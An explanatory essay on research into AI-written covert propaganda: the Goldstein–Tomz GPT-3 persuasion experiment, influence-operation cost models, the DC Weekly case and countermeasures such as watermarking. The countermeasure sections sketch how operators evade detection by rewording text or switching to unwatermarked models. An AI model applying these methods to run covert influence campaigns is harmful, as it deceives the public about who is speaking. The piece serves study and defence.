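# Goldstein, Tomz and Colleagues on AI-Written Propaganda, Its Source and Its Disclosure

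## The researchers, covert propaganda and three meanings of "source"

Propaganda is information that a government, party or firm designs to shape what people think, in its own interest. It can be open, like a state broadcaster's news bulletin, or covert, reaching readers through fake social media accounts or news websites that hide who runs them. From 2020 onward, AI systems could write passable English articles on demand, and people who study covert campaigns began to worry that propagandists would use these systems. Josh Goldstein, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford University, and three co-authors investigated part of that worry by testing whether a foreign propagandist could use AI to write articles that persuade Americans.

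Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, found that articles by GPT-3, a text-writing system OpenAI announced in 2020, were nearly as persuasive as articles from real Russian and Iranian campaigns. Among people who read the GPT-3 articles, 43.5% agreed with the main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda. Readers were not told who had written the articles. They learned only after finishing the survey that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain falsehoods. The study therefore shows how well the articles persuade readers who have had no warning.

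Goldstein also led an earlier, more speculative work with a team that did not include Tomz. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) considered how systems like GPT-3 might change covert campaigns and what might limit the harm.

### Influence operations

The 2023 report defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The definition does not depend on whether the message is true, so it includes a campaign that spreads accurate news through invented people. Someone who sincerely posts false claims under his own name is not running an influence operation. The operator does not have to be foreign. In 2021 Twitter removed a campaign supporting the Tanzanian government that had used false copyright complaints against Tanzanian activists.

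Persuasion is only one possible aim of propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues also list activating people who already hold a belief and distracting an audience from a story the operator dislikes. Distraction can work even if no one believes the content, because the operator only needs to take up people's attention.

Propagandists hide the source of a message because people may act on it when they would ignore it if they knew who sent it. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake accounts that posed as Black Americans and as conservative American activists, and sent direct messages to members of both communities. In 2016 it used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside the same Islamic centre in Houston, and real people turned up. Probably few of them would have come if a Russian agency had invited them openly.

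A borrowed identity makes an interested party look like a neighbour or an independent witness. Renée DiResta, a co-author of the 2023 report, calls one version of this "information laundering" in an interview, McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*. Russian state-linked outlets embedded tweets as evidence for their stories, but the supposed journalists who posted them were created by Russian troll factories. Hiding the source also has a more practical purpose. Social media companies look for influence operations and delete them, and an operation they find early has less chance to affect anyone.

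Secrecy does not always matter much to the operator, though. Goldstein says in the same interview that exposure can lower trust in everything people read, which some states want anyway. Goldstein and DiResta also argue, in *Full-Spectrum Propaganda in the Social Media Era*, that states now run open and covert channels side by side, sometimes with one citing the other.

### Actual author, stated author and sponsor

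The "source" of a covert article can reasonably mean at least three things. The actual author is the person or AI that wrote the text. The stated author is whoever the reader is told wrote it. The sponsor is the state, firm or campaign on whose behalf someone spreads the article.

Suppose a 200-word article about Marovia, an invented country, is headlined "Sanctions leave Marovia's hospitals without insulin". The article's text is identical in every row of this table.

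| Case | Actual author | Stated author | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A clerk in Marovia's information ministry | Anna Reed, a nurse in Ohio | Marovia's government |
| Different actual author | A language model, at the clerk's request | Anna Reed, a nurse in Ohio | Marovia's government |
| Different stated author | The clerk | An AI system | Marovia's government |
| Different sponsor | The clerk, moonlighting | Anna Reed, a nurse in Ohio | A drug exporter that wants the sanctions lifted |

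A reader who moves from the starting point to the language model's version sees no change, and so has nothing to react to. The actual author can affect an uninformed reader only through the words. But changing the stated author from the Ohio nurse to "an AI system" may make the reader trust the article less (or more), although every word is the same. This can happen even when the attribution is false, as it is in the table, where the clerk wrote the article.

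The sponsor is hidden in all four cases, which matters for any proposal to label AI-written text. An accurate label on the language model's version would correct the reader about Anna Reed but leave the ministry hidden, while a notice that only named the ministry would leave the reader mistaken about Anna Reed.

In their experiment, Goldstein and colleagues varied only the actual author. Some respondents read the original propaganda and others read GPT-3's versions. The researchers told neither group who the author or sponsor was. The table holds the text fixed, but the experiment could not, because GPT-3 wrote new articles on the same topics. The researchers wanted to measure the effect of these differences in wording. Strictly speaking, the sponsors also differed, because the GPT-3 articles were ordered by researchers standing in for the propagandist and not by a state, but respondents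 had no way to notice this.

Outside a survey, the three can be hard to identify. Hanks (2024), in *Study: AI propaganda is dangerously persuasive*, described a reply to a 2023 post from the account of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The reply, from an account called "Nikki" with a picture of a young woman, was a chatbot's refusal to write hateful or harassing content. Whoever ran the account had apparently pasted in the output without reading it. The stated author was Nikki, and the actual author was almost certainly OpenAI's ChatGPT. The sponsor, if there was one, remains unknown. Goldstein told Hanks that he knew of few AI-assisted campaigns that anyone had definitively traced to a state.

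### How GPT-3 writes an article

A language model is an AI system that produces text in response to text. It is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of writing, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these numbers. It writes by predicting a likely next piece of text, adding that to the existing text, and predicting again.

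This procedure does not include any fact-checking. Stafford's review, which has the same title as the 2024 paper, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, reprints one of the experiment's GPT-3 articles, about American drone strikes. The article is mostly grammatical and reads like a news report, but its figures contradict each other. It attributes more than ten deaths a day to the strikes, then in the next sentence gives averages of seven a month and four a week.

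The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and its contents influence the output. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, showed how much a few examples in the prompt can help. If a prompt contains several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, the model tends to translate that last sentence into French because a translation is the likeliest continuation. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning, although the model's internal numbers do not change and the examples affect the output only while they are in the prompt.

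Goldstein, Tomz and their co-authors used the same method with propaganda. They gave GPT-3 three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, which set the style and structure, and then a sentence or two from the article they wanted to imitate, which set the topic. After three short pieces of slanted foreign news, a fourth is the natural continuation. A propagandist would need some old articles to copy this method, but little programming skill and no special version of the model.

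Brown and colleagues had already reported that people found it difficult to tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. But an article can pass as human work without convincing anyone, and no study before the 2024 paper had compared the persuasiveness of AI propaganda with that of real propaganda.

### What a survey experiment can show

In a randomised survey experiment, researchers randomly choose what each respondent reads before answering their questions. Here respondents said how far they agreed with a thesis statement, the researchers' one-sentence summary of what a propaganda article was meant to make readers believe. One such statement was that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

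The control condition consists of answers from people who had read no article on the topic. It is needed because some people agree with almost any claim beforehand. About a quarter of respondents agreed with these thesis statements without reading an article. Had the researchers questioned only people who had read the propaganda, they would have attributed all of that prior agreement to it. Each respondent answered questions on four topics without reading about them and read articles on two others, with the topics chosen at random. Random assignment makes the people who read an article on drones similar, on average, to the people who did not, including in ways nobody thought to measure. If the readers then agree more often, by more than chance would produce, the article is the likely cause.

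People who study live campaigns rarely have such clean evidence. They tend to count clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues call inadequate proxies for influence. Even comparing users who engaged with a fake account with those who did not doesn't reliably show the account's influence, since the two groups may have held different opinions from the start.

This clarity comes from the experiment's artificial design. Stafford praises the team for publishing its analysis plan in advance and sharing its data and the articles, but he doubts that the answers reflect real persuasion. Respondents read a text that made a claim, then said whether they agreed with it, and a person with no strong view might reasonably go along with it. Stafford asks whether they would bet on the claim or change their vote over it. The researchers also did not test whether the effect lasted.

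If respondents were just being agreeable, as this objection supposes, the gap between readers and non-readers overstates how much propaganda of either kind changes minds. Agreeableness would distort the gap between GPT-3's readers and the original articles' readers less, since both groups had just read an article asserting the claim. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-3 could match the human propagandists than that the human propagandists were persuasive.

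Goldstein warned in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) that the articles concerned foreign policy, where people may know little and may not have made up their minds. He expected AI propaganda to change opinions less on questions such as which candidate to support.

### The people and the order of events

The two works came from overlapping groups of researchers. One group was at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms and got research access to GPT-3 in 2020. DiResta, then its technical research manager, recalls that the model's usefulness to propagandists was quickly obvious. Goldstein was a fellow there after a doctorate at Oxford on foreign influence operations, and then moved to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre.

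His co-authors on the experiment had different backgrounds. Tomz had long experience with the method. Stanford University lists among his publications an experiment on 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries. The voters considered an imaginary Russian attack, and Tomz and two colleagues randomly varied which country Russia attacked and whether that country belonged to NATO. Shelby Grossman, a political scientist, and Jason Chao, a master's student in computer science, both worked at the Observatory. Alex Stamos was its founding director. Before that he was chief security officer at Facebook, where he led the company's investigation into manipulation of the 2016 American election, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's profile *Alex Stamos*.

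The 2023 report had authors from the Observatory, CSET and OpenAI. Girish Sastry of OpenAI was also an author of the original GPT-3 paper. Goldstein and Sastry's co-authors were DiResta, Micah Musser, Matthew Gentzel and Katerina Sedova. The team acknowledged that having several authors who worked for AI developers might bias their perspective.

That team began with a two-day workshop in October 2021, where Grossman joined other experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy, 30 in all. The experiment's survey went out in December 2021. The report appeared in January 2023 and cited the experiment, which was then an unpublished working paper. *PNAS Nexus* published the finished paper in February 2024. In September 2024 the same five authors restated it for policymakers in a brief, also called *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*.

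The survey took place in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The model in the experiment is now several generations old. Few Americans had ever used a text-writing AI at the time, and a respondent reading a slightly clumsy news article had little reason to suspect that one had written it. By February 2026, ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users. Readers may have become warier of unfamiliar articles since the survey, or so used to machine-written prose that they no longer notice it, but the 2021 answers cannot show which.

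## The experiment comparing GPT-3 with Russian and Iranian propaganda

Goldstein and colleagues started with six English-language articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns probably aligned with Russia or Iran. They used whole articles instead of tweets as a harder test, because language models' output tended to get worse as it got longer.

Of the six original propaganda articles, three were about the war in Syria, one about American drone strikes, one about sanctions on Iran and Russia, and one about the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 wrote three articles for each original, 18 in all, because it produces a different text each time and a single output could have been a fluke. The researchers discarded outputs shorter than 686 characters or longer than 1,936 to keep the lengths close to the originals'. They applied no other filter at this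 stage, so weak articles stayed in.

The survey company Lucid recruited American adults to match the country's geography and demographics. The researchers turned away people who failed attention checks and dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 participants. Each participant read two articles, one about Syria and one about another topic.

There was no separate control group, because the same people rated four topics without reading anything and two others after reading about them. Goldstein and colleagues describe this design in both the paper and their later policy brief, though Stanford HAI's news article describes three groups of participants.

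### The border-wall claim, from article to answer

The researchers summarized the main point of the border-wall article as "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall". They prompted GPT-3 with the original article's own wording of that point and collected three outputs, each with a headline and an article.

Each respondent read about one of three topics unrelated to Syria: the wall, drones or sanctions. Roughly a third read about the wall, some in the original article and others in one of GPT-3's versions. The remaining 5,500 or so rated the statement about the wall without reading either. Everyone chose from five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and percent agreement is the share who chose one of the top two.

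Two of GPT-3's three articles about the wall, the second and third, were significantly less persuasive than the original. One of its articles on Syrian oil was too, but on most topics each GPT-3 article was about as persuasive as the real one. These results suggest that a propagandist who generated a single article about the wall and posted it without checking it would have had a two-in-three chance of posting one clearly weaker than the original.

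### The results

For the overall figures, the researchers weighted topics equally, and GPT-3 articles equally within each topic. The last column below shows each gain divided by the original propaganda's 23-point gain.

| What respondents read | Percent agreement | Gain over no article (points) | Share of the original's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4 | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4 | 23.0 | 100% |
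| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5 | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, two off-message articles removed | 45.6 | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4 | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts and best of three outputs | 52.7 | 28.3 | 123% |

The last three rows simulate a propagandist who puts in some work. For the first of them, a person read all 18 articles and found two in which neither the headline nor the body made the claim in the thesis statement. In their brief, Goldstein and colleagues attribute GPT-3's shortfall to those two, but removing them closed only 2.1 points of a 3.9-point gap. At least three articles did significantly worse than the originals, so at least one of them made its claim and still persuaded fewer people.

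The edited prompts represent what a propagandist could do with a fluent English speaker on staff. The original articles contained typos and grammatical mistakes, so the researchers cleaned up the example articles in the prompt. They also replaced the sentences from the original with their own thesis statement.

The 52.7% figure comes from editing the prompts and then choosing, for each topic, whichever of three outputs won the most agreement. Stanford HAI's article attributes the figure to discarding outputs that missed their intended point, which is much easier. Anyone who reads English can see that an output never mentions Saudi money, but identifying the most persuasive of three decent outputs takes a survey or a good guess.

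Respondents also judged whether each article was trustworthy, whether it aimed to report facts or push a viewpoint, whether it was well written, and whether its author's first language was English. GPT-3's articles were rated as well as or better than the original propaganda on all four questions. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that the originals did not set a high standard, since only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy and 52.4% thought them well written.

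The effects were similar across demographic groups, political leanings, news habits and time spent on social media. The researchers infer that AI propaganda could work on a wide range of people. That may be right, but Republicans and Democrats would also respond alike if neither group had thought much about Syrian oil, or if both were agreeing with whatever they had just read.

### Was the comparison fair?

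The researchers told GPT-3 what point to make, help the original authors didn't have, and then measured whether readers accepted that point. Some of the real articles made several points, and Goldstein and colleagues found it hard to pick the main one. If they picked wrongly, GPT-3's articles would have focused on the claim in the survey while the originals were mostly about something else. The problem is worst for the edited prompts, which contained the thesis statement itself.

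Goldstein and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and answer that GPT-3's articles also did about as well as the originals in ratings of credibility and style. This helps a little, because it shows that GPT-3's articles were no worse as articles. But an article that looks trustworthy need not change anyone's mind, and we can't tell from the ratings whether the researchers had identified the right thesis. To address this, independent readers could have written the thesis statements, or the survey could have asked about every claim in the originals.

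The researchers also made a statistical mistake with the curated articles. After removing the two off-message ones, they found no statistically significant difference from the originals and concluded that GPT-3 "was as persuasive". But a non-significant result means that chance could plausibly have produced the gap, not that there is no gap. The best estimate is still that the curated articles were 1.8 points behind. If the margin of error around 1.8 is wide enough to include zero, it must also extend to at least 3.6 points, which is nearly the whole gap from before curation. To show equality, the researchers would have had to name a difference too small to matter and then rule out anything larger.

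The best-of-three result has drawn the harshest criticism. Stafford dismisses it as circular, because discarding the lowest-scoring articles necessarily raises the average. He adds that the paper's main claims don't depend on it.

He is right about the arithmetic, though some of the rise could be real, because articles differ in quality and a propagandist who picked well would benefit. But the researchers used the same answers to choose the best articles and to score them, so an article could be chosen because its readers happened to be agreeable. The respondents read about 16,400 articles in total, drawn from 42 different ones (six originals and 18 from each kind of prompt), so an even split gives each article about 390 readers. By a rough calculation, the luckiest of three equally persuasive articles would then score about two points above their average. Choosing the best articles raised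 GPT-3's figure by 6.3 points. Luck alone probably doesn't account for that, but it could account for a good part of GPT-3's lead over the originals. The standard way to avoid this problem is to choose the best articles with half the respondents and score them with the other half, but no such step appears in the paper's main text.

The originals also had no second chance. Each topic had one human article, and nobody picked the best of three human drafts.

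*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a later paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested selection without the circularity. The researchers trained a model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor chose which one the person saw. This raised the persuasive effect of two open-source models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. For commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, from a base of 9.8. Software can therefore select more persuasive replies, but the gains in these conversations were modest.

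### How much of the 23 points would survive outside a survey?

The objections so far concern GPT-3's standing against the human propagandists. Others concern the size of the effect for both.

People gave the control answers without reading anything, so some of the 23 points may be the agreeableness that Stafford suspects. This would leave the 3.9-point gap roughly unchanged but alter the percentages in the table. If eight points of each gain were politeness, the original's real effect would be 15 points and GPT-3's 11.1, so GPT-3's effect would fall from 83% to 74% of the original's. A better check would be to have a control group read an article that asserts the claim without arguing for it, since reading an unrelated article would not fix the problem.

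Respondents also had to read the articles, and the researchers had already screened out the inattentive. Real propaganda has to find its readers first. Citizen Lab's *Burned After Reading* (2019) describes an Iran-aligned network that built 72 lookalike web domains, many of them imitating news outlets, and published at least 135 fake articles. The investigators had click counts for 44 shortened links. These drew 21,686 clicks in total, and three links accounted for about three quarters of them. Most of the network's articles probably had few readers, however persuasive they were. (It did get lucky occasionally. Reuters once reported a fake story about Qatar's World Cup as news, and had to retract it.)

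Goldstein and colleagues argue that their estimate may instead be too low, because each person read just one article on a topic. A propagandist with a language model could produce many versions of the same story in different styles, and people tend to find a claim more believable when they meet it repeatedly. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and repetition would not affect people who never see even one of the articles.

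The experiment's topics were also unfamiliar, and Goldstein warned that AI propaganda would probably have less effect on votes. Tomz added in the Stanford HAI article that narrow margins decide many elections, so a small effect can still matter.

Goldstein's and Tomz's claims can both be right. In a later experiment, reported in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages changed opinion much less on affirmative action than on healthcare for veterans, which supports Goldstein's claim. Supporting Tomz's claim would require an estimate of how many votes an article would change, and a 19-point shift on an obscure foreign-policy claim doesn't provide one. The estimate would also have to account for the other side's messages.

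### Newer models writing single messages

Goldstein and colleagues predicted that newer models would write propaganda "at least as persuasive" as GPT-3's, and probably better. Direct comparisons with GPT-3 are scarce. According to the 2024 review *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, ChatGPT had a stronger effect than GPT-3 in one task that involved tailoring political messages to their readers.

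The 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is more informative about how persuasiveness changes with model size. They had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues. Each message was 150 to 250 words, about the length of the propaganda articles. Nearly 26,000 American adults took part. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with seven billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3. None of the 24 models significantly outperformed messages written by human researchers.

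The researchers then examined how the better models' messages differed from the others. Length, readability, moral language and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Models were more persuasive when they wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the side they had been given, and once the researchers adjusted for this, model size no longer made a significant difference.

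This fits GPT-3's record, since its two off-message articles accounted for about half of its shortfall. The best models of 2024 already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so a propagandist using one could skip most of the checking. That is a real gain, but mainly in reliability. Hackenburg and colleagues expected larger models to be only slightly more persuasive, though they had not trained any of the models to persuade and thought that such training might raise the limit on persuasiveness.

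Later research has also found AI-written text persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British adults, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and one from the larger GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI can match human experts at writing static persuasive text.

These six or seven points don't show that AI has become less persuasive, because they aren't comparable with GPT-3's 19. The British figures are average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100, while the 19 points are an increase in the percentage of people who agreed. The British study also covered political issues in the respondents' own country. A fair test would show the same readers articles from a current model, articles from GPT-3 and real propaganda. The survey experiment in *Generative propaganda* at least used a real campaign, comparing articles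 that the Russian-linked site DC Weekly published before and after it adopted AI tools.

The cautious prediction, "at least as persuasive", is very likely true, but there is little evidence that a single short article would be much more persuasive.

### Newer models in conversation

AI has become more persuasive than people in conversation, where it can answer objections and keep supplying arguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message from the same model, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5.

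*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In August 2025 the researchers asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Conversations with four chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. An earlier study with some of the same authors used an older model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven exchanges, so the difference in format may explain part of the chatbots' advantage.

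Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI and humans hold text conversations with British adults about policy. The humans included championship debaters who had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional charity canvassers did.

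The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. Normally it wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way, which is much better evidence of a tie than GPT-3's non-significant gaps.

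The most likely explanation is the number of claims each AI made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness for both humans and AI. Accuracy seemed to matter little, and people were bad at noticing false claims. But Chen and colleagues found that telling a chatbot to rely on facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less so, which complicates this explanation.

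If AI's main advantage is volume, a 200-word article gives it little room to use that advantage. A covert operator would gain more by using a current model to run a fake account that replies to people than by having it rewrite the border-wall story. But the operator would need targets willing to talk. Participants in the 2026 study were paid, and their conversations had a median length of 14 minutes.

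Persuasive effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people retained 36% to 42% of the immediate change a month after talking to GPT-4o. When they went back to their 2026 participants after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect of one short article probably wouldn't last longer than that of a conversation. Surveying Goldstein and Tomz's respondents again would not settle this, because the researchers told them at the end of the survey that they had been reading propaganda, and any later answers would partly reflect that warning.

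## What AI does to the cost of propaganda, and whether its origin can be traced

A propagandist may want a language model even if its articles are no more persuasive than human-written ones, because the model may be cheaper. In the 2023 report, Goldstein and colleagues forecast changes in who runs influence operations, how they run them and what they publish. Cheaper text would attract new actors and help propaganda-for-hire firms that automate their writing. Operators would run bigger campaigns, test messages on several platforms more cheaply, and use chatbots to talk to targets one at a time. Their posts would contain fewer foreign-sounding mistakes. Investigators often find campaigns by spotting the same text in many accounts, so posts with varied wording would also be harder to discover.

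### When a language model is cheaper than a clerk

Suppose a propagandist pays a clerk w dollars an hour, and the clerk can write H posts an hour. Each post costs w/H. With a language model, the clerk reviews drafts instead, at a rate of R an hour. Each draft costs w/R in wages, plus a small amount c for running the model. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so the clerk has to review 1/p of them, on average, to get one post. AI is cheaper when

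(w/R + c) × 1/p < w/H

In practice c is tiny. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put the price of a tweet-length output from GPT-4 at about a quarter of a cent. If c is treated as zero, the wage cancels out and the condition becomes

R/H > 1/p

So AI pays if the clerk's speed advantage in reviewing over writing is greater than the number of drafts needed for one good post.

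According to press reports collected by Musser, Russian troll farms paid workers $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. A clerk who earns $5 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour falls within both ranges. If the same clerk can review 50 drafts an hour, 1,000 usable posts cost the following:

| Method | Drafts reviewed | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk writes everything | – | 100 | $500 |
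| AI, 15% of drafts usable | 6,667 | 133 | $667 |
| AI, 25% usable | 4,000 | 80 | $400 |
| AI, 89% usable | 1,125 | 22.5 | $113 |

The break-even point here is 20%. The last row uses GPT-3's results from the 2024 experiment, where 16 of 18 articles made the intended claim. At that rate, a clerk only has to review articles 12.5% faster than he writes them to break even, and almost anyone can read a 200-word article much faster than that. A stricter propagandist would also reject articles that make the claim badly, which would lower p and slow the reviewing. But if reading is ten times as fast as writing, AI still saves time as long as more than one draft in ten is usable.

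Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with different wages and speeds, and found that, on average, an operator breaks even when about 25% of the AI's drafts are usable. With 75% usable, the operator would save roughly $3 million on ten million posts. The weakest input is the speed advantage, which Musser based on studies of programmers using AI because no closer evidence was available.

A saving of three million dollars is small for a government that can afford ten million posts. Writing is also only part of the expense, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts may cost more. The saving probably matters most to small operators, for whom a few hundred hours of writing is a real obstacle. In 2019, for example, a single Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, and volunteers could not tell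 them from human ones.

AI companies could try to remove this saving by watching for propagandists and closing their accounts. Musser assumed that each closure takes up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. A company that caught one output in ten would make human writers the cheaper choice. But monitoring only removes the saving if the operator has no other model to use. If a downloadable model, which nobody can monitor, is 90% as good, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, because the operator switches models. Operators could also use foreign models. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026), in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, describes Russia using Chinese AI to spread falsehoods about the war.

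### What happened when DC Weekly adopted AI

DC Weekly was a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* covers the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until September 20 the site's operators copied stories from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, a Russian state outlet, almost word for word. Then they began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, with a slant of their choosing. The researchers could date the switch because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively.

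After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated AI's effect. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

The cost condition doesn't explain this increase very well. It compares AI with writing from scratch, but DC Weekly's operators had been copying text, which costs almost nothing. AI gave them wording that a search engine could not match to an original, in the tone they wanted, from sources they could not have used unaltered. They may also have spent less time reviewing. Anyone who had read the articles with the leaked notes would surely have deleted the notes, so at least some articles probably went out unread.

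The researchers then surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so, and respondents found the website about equally credible in both periods (the difference was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers conclude that the AI-assisted articles "maintained their persuasiveness". As with GPT-3's curated articles in the 2024 paper, a non-significant difference does not establish this, and with only ten articles from each period, the study could easily have missed a modest loss. However, GPT-3 was compared with better writing here, because the older articles were copied from practised partisan writers, while the propaganda in the earlier experiment was full of errors.

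The finding that AI made the site's topics more diverse is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured how many topics each article mixed together and averaged the results. A site that covered every topic, but only one per article, would score close to zero. The site's wider range of sources is better evidence that its coverage broadened.

So DC Weekly supports the forecast about scale and copied text, but not the forecast about new actors, because established propagandists ran it.

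Most of the site's articles served only to make it look like a working newspaper. Among them the operators placed over a dozen carefully invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated the false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. AI lowered the cost of producing the filler articles, but nothing in the study shows that it made the yacht story effective.

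Two of the researchers, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, have since studied attention instead of persuasion, following fabricated stories about Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduce that work by claiming that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and mostly try to change what people talk about. If that is right, a small loss of persuasiveness would matter little to such an operator, and doubling output might be very useful.

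### Where someone could intervene

A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the text and an audience that will believe it. Goldstein and colleagues sort possible countermeasures by which of these needs they target, and call the four categories model construction, model access, dissemination and belief formation. For example, developers could build models that stick more closely to facts, or restrict who may use them. Platforms could make users prove they are human before posting, and schools could teach people to check what they read.

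The team judges each measure by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can make it work. Social feasibility is whether the institutions that would have to act have the power and incentive to do so. Downside risk is the harm the measure might do, such as censorship, and impact is how far it would reduce the threat. A measure that does well on one criterion often does poorly on another. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would have a huge impact but is impossible, while warning people about AI text is easy but achieves little.

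Goldstein and colleagues endorsed no single measure and found none that did well on all four criteria. They assessed the three measures most relevant to tracing a text's origin as follows.

| Criterion | Models with detectable outputs | Cooperation between platforms and AI companies | Provenance standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Open question for text | Feasible for public posts, perhaps not for encrypted channels | Promising but unproven |
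| Social feasibility | Needs coordination among developers | Needs many separate partnerships | Some progress, but a robust version needs massive coordination |
| Downside risk | Few obvious risks if false alarms are rare | Few obvious risks if detection is accurate | Threatens privacy if records name the author |
| Impact | High if most or all models take part | Depends on how many companies take part | High only with radical changes to the internet |

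### Why short posts are hard to detect

Some detectors flag text that is too predictable, because language models tend to produce likely words. This works less well on larger models, which imitate a wider range of human writing. A user can also raise a setting called temperature to make the model produce unlikely words more often.

A developer can also watermark a model's text by adding a hidden statistical pattern to its choice of words, which a detector then looks for. Suppose that at every step a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured, and the model picks favoured words 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 40-word post by the model would contain about 24 favoured words, but about 13% of human posts of that length would contain at least as many by chance. A platform that acted on this evidence would therefore punish many innocent people. In 1,000 words, the model would use about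 600 favoured words, and the chance of a human using at least that many is less than one in a billion.

Twenty-five short posts add up to 1,000 words, so a platform could combine posts from one account, or from a group of accounts it already suspects, and test them together. Goldstein and colleagues likewise expected detection to need large batches of text, if it worked at all.

Google DeepMind published a working text watermark, SynthID-Text, in October 2024, after trying it in its Gemini chatbot. It partly solves the technical problem of tracing long texts when the company behind the model cooperates. But an operator can use a model with no watermark, or have such a model reword watermarked text, which replaces many of the word choices that carry the pattern.

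Investigators used to identify bot farms by their repetition, but AI has made this harder, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). The DC Weekly case suggests that investigators will still have other clues. Even after the site's wording became original, the researchers could often match an article to its source because the two had the same facts, quotations and pictures and appeared on the same day.

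### What AI companies can see

Goldstein and colleagues suggest that platforms and AI companies combine what they know, since a platform can't see who generated a post and an AI company can't see where its users' outputs end up. The AI company would store its model's outputs, and the platform would send it suspicious posts to compare with them. A match would identify the user who generated the post, and that user's other outputs could lead the platform to fake accounts it had missed.

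An operator can defeat exact matching by changing a few words. Looser matching catches edited posts but produces more false alarms. The method also does nothing about downloadable models, or about platforms that don't want to help. It does have an advantage over strict limits on who may sign up, which is that it barely inconveniences honest customers. (Storing everything they generate has a privacy cost, though, which the 2023 assessment leaves out.)

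AI companies have since begun to publish the misuse they find. OpenAI said in its first such report, in May 2024, that operators had used its tools to write comments in several languages, invent fake people and debug code. The tools helped them produce more content with fewer errors, but Michigan Public (2024) reported that none of the operations drew significant engagement from real people. In some of the few genuine replies, users called the posts fake.

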